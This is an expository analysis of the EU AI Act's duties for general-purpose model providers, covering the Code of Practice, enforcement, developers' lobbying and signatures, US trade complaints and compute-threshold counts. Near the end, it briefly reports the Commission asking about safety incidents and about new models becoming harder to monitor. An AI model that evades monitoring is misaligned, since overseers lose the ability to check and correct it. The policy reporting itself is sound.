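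### The Code of Practice and companies that stay outside it

The Act states the duties in general terms, so a provider could reasonably wonder how much testing or documentation is enough. The Code of Practice gives detailed answers. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it has three chapters:

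- The transparency chapter contains a form on which any provider can document its model.
- The copyright chapter sets out ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy.
- The safety and security chapter describes practices for managing systemic risks, and concerns only the few providers subject to Article 55.

Providers publish their training summaries using a separate template from the AI Office. The Commission also has another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organizations had signed by August 2026. A company that signed one code has not necessarily accepted the other.

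The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show compliance. Signatories can therefore rely on it until formal European standards replace it. They gain some legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden, and the Commission must take their commitments under the Code into account when setting fines.

A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties as one that does. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

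A firm that refuses to sign the EU Code still has to pay to comply with the Act, and may also have to persuade the Commission that its own approach is good enough. In the earlier example of two firms and one safeguard, the agreement was purely voluntary, so a firm could leave it, avoid the cost of the safeguard and earn 14.5. A company can accept the Act but object to the Code because it thinks some of the Code's measures go beyond the Act.

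In practice, the Code may also influence how regulators judge companies that haven't signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a non-signatory that uses a very different method will have more to explain.

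### What the Commission can do to a provider

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, it is €15 million, which could be a large share of a small developer's income. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines.

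The Commission set out its procedure for evaluating models in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand access to a model's weights, source code and servers, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. Amodei later offered similar access to outside evaluators at Anthropic, although they would have a permanent place in the company, while the Commission's would come for a particular evaluation. A developer that says it would open its models to inspection if its competitors had to do the same already faces a version of that rule in Europe.

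Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an urgent case, it can act sooner by ordering interim measures that keep the model off the EU market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and it sees initial evidence of an infringement.

### From duties on paper to the first requests

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including the power to fine, began only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a company selling an older model therefore has an advantage over a competitor with a new one. The advantage is probably small at the frontier, where companies replace their models often.

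EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that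 had not published a detailed training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", they seem to be legally binding on these companies, as Mondaq describes them. According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product rather than a model. But Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a model provider that fails to comply with a request for information.

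Chinese companies were among the recipients, as Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This is some evidence that the Commission is applying the Act to foreign providers beyond American ones. By 11 October, it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48 links those replies to safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the more than 30 companies to copyright and training summaries, so it is unclear which questions the Chinese companies received. It is also unclear whether they answered. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

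In September, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall under these rules, though it may have acted privately. Four months is a short time for such a case, and the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine.

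### A provider with no presence in the EU

A fine is a stronger threat to a company with European offices, bank accounts and customers than to one without them. If the Hangzhou company had none of these and refused to pay, the Commission would probably need help from Chinese courts, and courts generally do not collect fines for foreign regulators. The Commission has five years to enforce a fine once it is final, and each attempt to collect it restarts the five-year period. A company that hoped to open a European office later would therefore have a reason to pay.

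The representative required by Article 54 only partly solves this problem. The authorities can send their questions and demands to the representative instead of the provider, but the fines in Article 101 fall on the provider. A company could also break the law by releasing a model without appointing a representative, and the Commission would then have to pursue a company that had already ignored the law. Providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative, even if they have no presence in Europe.

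European regulators can often deal with foreign goods through the local companies that import or distribute them. The Act gives importers and distributors of AI systems their own duties, but Freshfields points out that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. A European business that builds a product on the Hangzhou company's model can complain to the European Commission about missing information through a channel the Commission opened in July 2026. The business does not take over the provider's duties merely by using the model. Even a business that modifies the model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

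The Commission can also restrict a company's access to the European market. This works well against a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, because the company can block European users and would lose their payments. It works less well once a model's weights have been published. If the Commission ordered the Hangzhou company to stop offering its model in Europe, people could still keep and share the copies they had already downloaded. The company would also lose little revenue if it had never charged for the model.

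These limits partly support companies' claim that foreign competitors will escape European rules, but they affect some competitors much more than others. A Chinese company that only publishes model weights has less reason to comply than one that sells AI services to European businesses, which needs its customers' trust and could lose them. It could be just as hard to enforce the rules against an American company without European offices or revenue.

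### Models for other markets

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, so a company that sells a model with such risks in Europe has to consider how it made the model as well as how people use it. A company that never places the model on the EU market has no such duty, and could train a very dangerous model in California for American customers without breaking the Act.

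The EU's rules therefore equalize duties among companies that sell in Europe, but they do not equalize costs between those companies and competitors that sell only elsewhere. Suppose the San Francisco company evaluates its model to meet the Act's requirements and sells it in Europe and Brazil. The Hangzhou company offers a similar model in Brazil and China but not in Europe. The San Francisco company has paid for an evaluation that its competitor in Brazil did not need. It may still be better off, because it also has European customers. But if complying costs a company more than its European business is worth, it can leave the EU market and develop the same model for customers elsewhere.

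## How did frontier developers respond to the EU's rules and Code of Practice?

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act took effect, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company might leave the EU if it could not comply. The proposed law applied to every company that offered a model there, so OpenAI's competitors in Europe would have had the same duties. A company that objected to the Act therefore probably disliked the duties themselves, rather than fearing that its rivals in that market would escape them. Some companies did complain about competition, however.

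### OpenAI and the "high risk" label

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft placed its strictest duties on "high risk" uses of AI, including many in education and employment. Legislators later considered treating general-purpose systems as high risk too, whatever people used them for. The developers would then have had to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

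*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. The paper argued that GPT-3, an early language model, was not high risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that choose a high-risk use, not on those that build the model.

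That argument is about which companies the rules should cover, but it doesn't concern competitors. It would have moved duties from every model developer to its customers, for example from OpenAI to a recruitment agency that used its model to screen applicants. The agency knows how it uses the model and OpenAI may not, which is a fair reason to give the agency some of the duties. But the agency cannot retrain the model and is probably much smaller. In Perrigo's account, OpenAI never complained that a rival developer would escape the rules.

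OpenAI also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if people could mistake its output for human work, arguing that a separate duty to label such output was enough. It wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also asked to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it, which could have improved safety as well as reduced the cost of compliance.

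Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but said no when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum. If he is right, this counts against the universality argument. OpenAI called its approach to reducing risks "industry-leading" in its paper, so a law that required the same measures of everyone would have burdened OpenAI less than its competitors. OpenAI could reply that the high-risk rules would have required much more than it already did, and its request about safety updates partly supports that reply.

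The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It put "foundation models", large models trained on large quantities of data, in a separate category with fewer duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category, which is narrower than endorsing the whole Act. Its spokesperson also said that policymakers had asked for the 2022 paper. It is uncertain how much OpenAI contributed to the change, because larger companies were lobbying in the same direction.

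Altman made his remark about leaving the EU on 24 May in London, three weeks before that vote. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). He called the law "not inherently flawed" but said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do to meet the high-risk requirements. The German broadcaster DW reported that he also told Reuters the draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard it would be "pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused him of attempting "blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

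Altman's threat to leave makes more sense if he thought OpenAI could not meet the duties, or if he was bargaining over them. It makes little sense as a complaint about unequal rules, because competitors who stayed would have taken OpenAI's European customers. The draft did not change in those two days, so he had probably overstated the danger. In public, at least, he did not oppose strict regulation as such. Eight days before the London remark, he had asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI systems.

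### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

In the second half of 2023, the main opposition came from two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports that Mistral had only 22 employees but met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. As a minister in 2022, he had said Europe needed more AI regulation, but he later helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023.

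Both start-ups feared that heavy regulation of foundation models would put them at a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The Act would have bound those competitors too whenever they sold in Europe, but the same duties could still have been a heavier burden for the start-ups. If compliance cost every provider €5 million a year, it would take 25 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns €20 million, but only 0.025 percent of the revenue of a company that earns €20 billion. A European start-up may also depend on its home market, while a Californian company can pay for compliance out of sales elsewhere or choose not to sell in Europe.

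Extending the law to more competitors would have solved neither problem. An exemption for small companies would have solved the first, but the start-ups asked for something broader. Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a foundation model to a programming language in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He argued that governments respond to malware written in C by banning the malware, not by regulating C. This objection is to the content of the law, so it would apply equally if every developer in the world had to follow the same rules. Accepting it would have freed OpenAI and Google, as well as Mistral, from regulation of their models.

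The two companies' governments adopted much of this position. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing a code of conduct for foundation models in place of rules in the Act itself, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept to the code, and nobody could punish them for breaking it. Such a code would therefore not have been a rule that bound every company.

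Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in December, after 36 hours of talks, to keep binding duties but reserve the heavier ones mainly for models above a compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model that met it. Mensch then called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", though he still worried that it might force Mistral to disclose business secrets. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said the law was fine after improvements "on the finish line".

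If Corporate Europe Observatory was right about GPT-4, Mistral had obtained lighter duties for itself and, for the time being, heavier ones for its best-known American competitor. Mensch's satisfaction doesn't show whether he cared about the duties, his company's position against OpenAI, or both, but it does suggest that uniform treatment was not his aim. He never said that Mistral could accept the heavier duties if OpenAI had them too, and once OpenAI had them, he was content for Mistral to have lighter ones.

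The larger American companies may have gained from the start-ups' campaign without having to run it. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who wrote that people involved in the negotiations had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing alone does not establish that it had, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a silent company is neutral when another company is already making its case.

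### Asking for two more years

The Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply for another year. Meanwhile, the Commission invited companies to join the AI Pact, a set of voluntary promises to prepare for the law. OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined in September. Meta did not, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among over 100 companies* reported that it had also stopped officially offering some of its Llama models for download in the EU. Meta complained of regulatory uncertainty, and that year it signed a letter with companies including Spotify and SAP about "inconsistent regulatory decision-making" on the data it could use for training. This objection resembles the complaint about a patchwork, and a company can make it even about a law that binds all its rivals.

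Mensch said in March 2025 that the Act had been premature but was "in a workable state", and that Europe's fragmented market was a bigger problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). Four months later, Mistral nevertheless signed an open letter with Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML that asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The companies said they needed a reasonable time to comply and wanted amendments to simplify the rules (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). A group that represents Apple, Google and Meta, together with several European companies, also asked for a delay of at least two years. The EU refused (Jackson, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, 2025).

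The companies had some grounds for complaint. The experts drafting the Code of Practice were supposed to finish by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, only about three weeks before the duties began. In June, the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready. A few months would have made up for the ten-week delay, but the companies asked for two years and for changes to the law, so they probably wanted lighter duties as well as more time.

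A two-year delay would have applied to every provider selling in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, so it could not have corrected an inequality among them. It could have helped them against competitors that sell only elsewhere by saving them the cost of compliance, but it would have done so by removing a universal rule from the European market.

### Who signed the Code

The leading developers announced their decisions on the Code over the following three weeks. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that providers with a model already on the market had to sign before 1 August. This deadline may explain why several waited until the last days of July.

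| Developer | Decision | Date in 2025 | What it said about the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed in full | Announced by 11 July | Workable, but had asked for a two-year pause |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Announced 11 July | A framework for compliance; wanted simpler rules for start-ups |
| Meta | Refused | 18 July | Creates legal uncertainty and exceeds the Act |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Announced 21 July | Advances transparency, safety and accountability; should stay flexible |
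| Google | Signed in full | Announced 30 July | May help Europeans get secure AI tools; could slow AI in Europe |
| xAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Announced 31 July | Part promotes safety; the rest harms innovation |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | On the first list, 1 August | Declined to comment in mid-July |
| Amazon | Signed in full | On the first list, 1 August | Did not answer a request for comment in mid-July |
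| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | Not on the list | | |

Anthropic was the most favourable. It wrote in its announcement that the industry needed transparency rules that hold companies accountable, and that the Code's requirements built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that already follows much of a code has less to change if it signs, so Anthropic may have had a commercial motive as well as a safety one. It also asked for flexibility, citing a recent change to its own policy on which attackers its security measures had to stop. Such flexibility can let a company correct a mistake or lower its standard.

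In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code, so it cared whether the Code would count as a way to comply with the law. The rest of the announcement was largely about business. OpenAI said EU countries were among its largest subscriber markets and presented a programme to expand there. Axios reported that OpenAI also complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe.

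Google had more objections, all about content, but agreed to the whole text. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the company worried about departures from existing EU copyright law, slow approvals and demands that could expose trade secrets. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Google would not opt out of any measure. Google acknowledged in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first draft, and thanked the EU for the chance to comment. Google therefore accepted a text that had moved in its direction while it was lobbying, though other companies and governments had commented too.

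xAI made a sharper distinction. It said that part of the Act and the Code promoted AI safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". The company objected to particular duties, and its signature matched what it said. xAI did not claim that its rivals would escape these duties, and most of them had just agreed to follow the same chapters.

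Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Jackson. Kaplan also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and shared the concerns of businesses that wanted to pause the law's implementation, so his objection seems to have extended beyond the Code to European regulation more generally. He did not make his objection depend on what Meta's competitors had to do.

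The European Commission's list of signatories still did not include the Chinese developers in September 2026. Meta had publicly explained its refusal to sign, but absence from the list does not reveal a developer's reasons. A Chinese developer might have decided that the Code was too strict, preferred to prove its compliance in another way, or paid little attention to a market in which it earned almost nothing. An American developer could still say that its Chinese competitors had not accepted the Code, but the law covered those competitors too.

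### Were the signatories at a disadvantage?

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, complained about unequal burdens. The day after the Commission published the Code, its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said that without improvements "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". Stieffatre also reports, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*, that the association considered the Code too prescriptive and thought its copyright section had become worse.

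On its face, this is the collective action problem again, with companies that volunteer taking on a burden their rivals avoid. The EU could have removed that disadvantage either by making the Code's measures compulsory for everyone or by weakening them. CCIA asked for weaker measures. Its members might well have rejected compulsory ones, but an association that mainly wanted equal treatment would have had a reason to at least raise that option.

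The claim is also doubtful because non-signatories must still obey the Act. The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), says that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance and that the Commission had announced stricter checks on everyone else. Bertuzzi, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which would be an odd complaint if signing put them at a disadvantage.

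Amazon and Google, both members of CCIA, signed the Code within three weeks of CCIA's statement. They may have thought the association was wrong about their own costs, or valued legal certainty and good relations with the Commission more than the cost of the extra measures. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, was milder than CCIA. It welcomed the final Code's better protection of trade secrets but asked for more time to comply.

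### Why a signature is weak evidence

The AI Act already imposed duties on companies, so signing the Code was only a choice about how to meet them. A company that opposed the Act would still sign if following the Code were cheaper than designing its own method and persuading the Commission to accept it. A company that campaigned for the Act would make the same choice if it faced the same costs. A signature therefore shows that a company found the Code cheaper, but not whether it wanted the law.

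A refusal to sign is ambiguous for the same reason. If some of the Code's measures raised the cost of following it to 3, a company that supported the Act could reasonably decline to sign. This could apply to Meta because its Llama models are open-weight. Still, Meta gave up a simpler way to comply and could expect closer attention from regulators, so it must have thought the Code's measures were costly or seen political value in refusing. A decision to sign is less informative than Meta's refusal because a company that signs gains the benefits immediately.

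The statements companies made when they signed are somewhat better evidence of their views than the signatures. Anthropic praised the aims of the safety rules and xAI supported the part on safety, while Google mostly described risks to European growth. But praise is weak evidence when the duty exists anyway. Companies' positions in the years before the Act passed, when they could still hope to prevent it, are more useful evidence. In that period, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha all argued for lighter duties on model developers.

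### From signing to enforcement

Meta and xAI kept the positions they had taken in July 2025. A year later, Meta had still not signed the Code and xAI had accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. OpenAI moved closer to the EU, at least in its public statements. In 2026, it backed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content and pointed out that it had been the first American company to sign the earlier one. It had been adding information about origin to its images since 2024, so the labelling code may have required little new from it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes its work since May 2026 helping European cybersecurity agencies use its models for defence. OpenAI can choose the terms of this cooperation, which it could not do in an investigation.

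The industry's requests for delay succeeded in part when the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that the Commission proposed the delay amid growing pressure from "business and lobby groups", a description too broad to show the position of any one frontier developer. Mistral had asked for a pause of the whole Act in 2025, as had Google and Meta through a group that represents them, but those requests do not show that the companies supported the narrower delay that legislators adopted a year later.

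The Omnibus is a poor test of the universality argument because it did not change the general-purpose rules or which frontier developers had to comply with them. A company could have supported it because technical standards were late, because it sold high-risk products, or because it hoped one delay would lead to another.

Mistral AI has also complained in a white paper about overlapping regulations and fragmented European markets. A single set of rules for the whole EU would address this complaint, and the AI Act comes closer to that than 27 national laws would. But such overlap can also arise between the Act and other EU laws, and binding more competitors to the Act would not reduce it.

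Enforcement should reveal more about developers than signing the code did, because a promise will no longer satisfy the Commission. How much it reveals will depend on how closely officials can check compliance. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had called for active enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If it did, those companies would face more scrutiny than smaller providers with the same basic duties, and might object to the unequal enforcement.

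By November, the Commission had asked two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A frank answer could give the Commission grounds to fine a company or order it to change a model, so giving one would be riskier for the company than signing the Code was.

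## Are the EU's AI rules aimed at American companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission questioned about their safety incidents, are both American. Since early 2025, American officials have accused the EU of using its digital laws against American companies. If that is true of the AI Act, the Act isn't really a universal rule for the EU market, and an American developer could oppose it while sincerely saying that it would accept a rule that also bound its rivals.

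But most of the accusations concern other laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest online platforms can treat the businesses and users that depend on them. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. Several countries also have digital services taxes on the revenue of large online companies. None of these measures sets duties for training or testing a general-purpose model, though the Digital Services Act can apply to an AI tool on a platform. Help Net Security reported that the Commission used the act in January 2026 to investigate X over the Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform.

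### What American officials said

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance came close to accusing foreign governments of aiming AI rules at American companies. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments might be "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies with international footprints", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He also warned EU countries against overregulation in general, which is a different complaint, because a rule can be too heavy for everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank, put the accusation more strongly in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, taking him to mean that Europe should end its "quest to punish American AI market leaders at every juncture".

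President Trump set out a broader policy in the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (21 February 2025). He wrote that foreign governments had adopted rules on digital services that were "more burdensome and restrictive" for American companies than for their own. He promised tariffs in response to any foreign fine, tax or other burden that was discriminatory or disproportionate. "Disproportionate" could cover a law that treats every company alike but costs American companies more. The memorandum covers digital taxes, limits on data flows and rules on online speech, but doesn't mention AI.

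Later in 2025, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the AI Code of Practice. But the French company Mistral had the same choice, and it signed too. Pressure on every developer to sign might be objectionable without discriminating against American companies.

In August 2025, days after the EU and the United States formalized a trade deal, Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes, laws or rules he considered discriminatory. Avaz's *EU se suočava s prvim testom nakon krhkog trgovinskog primirja s Trampom* reports that he promised large additional tariffs and limits on American chip exports. The threat was broad enough to cover the AI Act, although the administration's repeated complaints had been about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

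The Office of the US Trade Representative followed in December. It complained of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" and named companies that had benefited from access to the American market, including Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Spotify, according to TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026*. The administration was therefore prepared to threaten Mistral, a European AI developer, over the EU's treatment of American companies, even though Mistral must also comply with the AI Act.

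The American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, linked the dispute to AI in March 2026. He argued that Europe needed American data centres and hardware to take part in the AI economy, and so could not over-regulate American companies and fine them enormous sums. Infobae's *El embajador de EEUU en la UE insta a Europa* (2026) lists three fines beside his remarks, but none were issued under the AI Act. X was fined €120 million under the Digital Services Act, while Meta was fined €200 million and Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

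Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that American lawmakers urged Trump in July to open a trade investigation into the same two laws. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies that month, but Soares explains that he was reacting to an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act.

American officials had a more direct reason to complain about the AI Act once the Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models on 2 August, but Puzder's main complaints were still about other laws. On 14 August, he pressed the EU to ease its rules on companies' environmental and social impact, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*. ABC Color's *EE.UU. pide a la UE desregular y admite dudas sobre el futuro* (2026) reported that in November he named the EU's carbon border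 charge and its deforestation rules as the main points of friction.

He also objected in November that European sustainability laws regulate what American companies do in the United States. An American official could make a similar objection to the AI Act, whose copyright provisions arguably cover training done in Virginia. That objection concerns how far the law extends rather than whom it favours, since a French developer that trained its model in Virginia would have the same duty as an American one.

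### What the developers said

When the leading American developers announced in July 2025 whether they would sign the Code, Meta, xAI and Google criticized its content, but a French or Chinese company could have made any of the same complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic signed without claiming that the Code singled out American companies.

After the Commission fined Meta in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which is separate from the EU's AI rules, Meta's Joel Kaplan said the EU was trying to handicap successful American businesses while letting European and Chinese companies operate under different standards. Three months later, he gave other reasons for refusing to sign the Code.

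Developers may also have complained to their government in private. Trump's memorandum ordered the Trade Representative to create a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harm them disproportionately. A company that used it would not have needed to criticize the Commission in public, so a developer's public silence is only weak evidence that it considers the AI Act fair.

### Discrimination in law and in effect

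A law can discriminate against foreign companies openly, by giving them duties that local companies do not have, or in effect, if the same words apply to everyone but give local companies an advantage. International trade law covers both. Under the national-treatment rule in the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization treaty, a country that has agreed to open a service sector must generally treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than similar domestic ones. Identical treatment can break this rule if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers.

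Applying the rule therefore takes more than counting the companies a law covers. Suppose six American companies and one French company sell powerful models in Europe. A safety law that covers all seven will mostly burden Americans, but the French company has the same duties and gains no advantage. If the legislature sets the threshold just above the French company's model, only the six Americans have to comply. They have a good case that the law discriminates against them if the French model competes with theirs and poses similar risks. If the French model is much weaker and safer, the legislature has a reason for the difference that doesn't depend on nationality.

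The AI Act's wording does not single out American companies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the July 2026 changes to the text, shows that Article 2 still covers providers wherever they are established. The Act does treat foreign providers differently in one respect, since many must appoint a representative in the EU. This adds a small cost for American and Chinese companies alike, and gives the authorities a contact in the EU, which they would already have for a company based in Paris.

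Other European measures openly favour local companies. In June 2026, the EU announced plans to prefer European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China*. An American company could fairly call that discrimination by origin and reasonably suspect the same motive behind other EU rules. But the plans cover government purchasing and do not change any developer's duties under the AI Act.

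### Which countries' models pass the threshold

The research institute Epoch AI estimates how much computation developers used to train their models. Its list of 33 models at or above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations breaks down as follows by the developer's home country.

| Home country | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
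| China | 4 | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI |
| France | 2 | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco |

American companies account for 79 percent of the models and 58 percent of the developers. Any rule based on compute would be expected to cover a large share of American companies, because five of them held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and other American companies held some of the rest.

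The share of European models is a better test of whether the threshold spares local companies. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites Stanford University figures that count 40 American, 14 Chinese and 3 European foundation models of all sizes. Europe had about 5 percent of these models, and it has about 6 percent of those above the threshold. The two counts use different methods and cover different periods, and one more French model would change the result noticeably. Still, they give no sign that the threshold favors European developers.

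The EU could also have chosen a different threshold. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and the next table shows how many of those 25 would exceed various thresholds.

| Threshold (operations) | American | Chinese | French | Saudi | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 18 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 72% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
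| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10^26 (New York) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A higher threshold would have covered fewer American models, but nearly all the models it covered would have been American. If the EU had wanted to burden American developers and spare Mistral, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have served it better than the one it chose. Of the models on this list, New York's threshold covers only American ones, and that isn't evidence that New York is hostile to American companies.

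These counts are rough. Epoch AI's list stops in about mid-2025, and developers at the frontier have increased their training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, so more companies have probably passed the threshold since then. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from a model's test scores. When it checked this method, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI also could not rule out that 22 further models had passed the threshold, and its estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large is close enough to the threshold that the model might fall below it.

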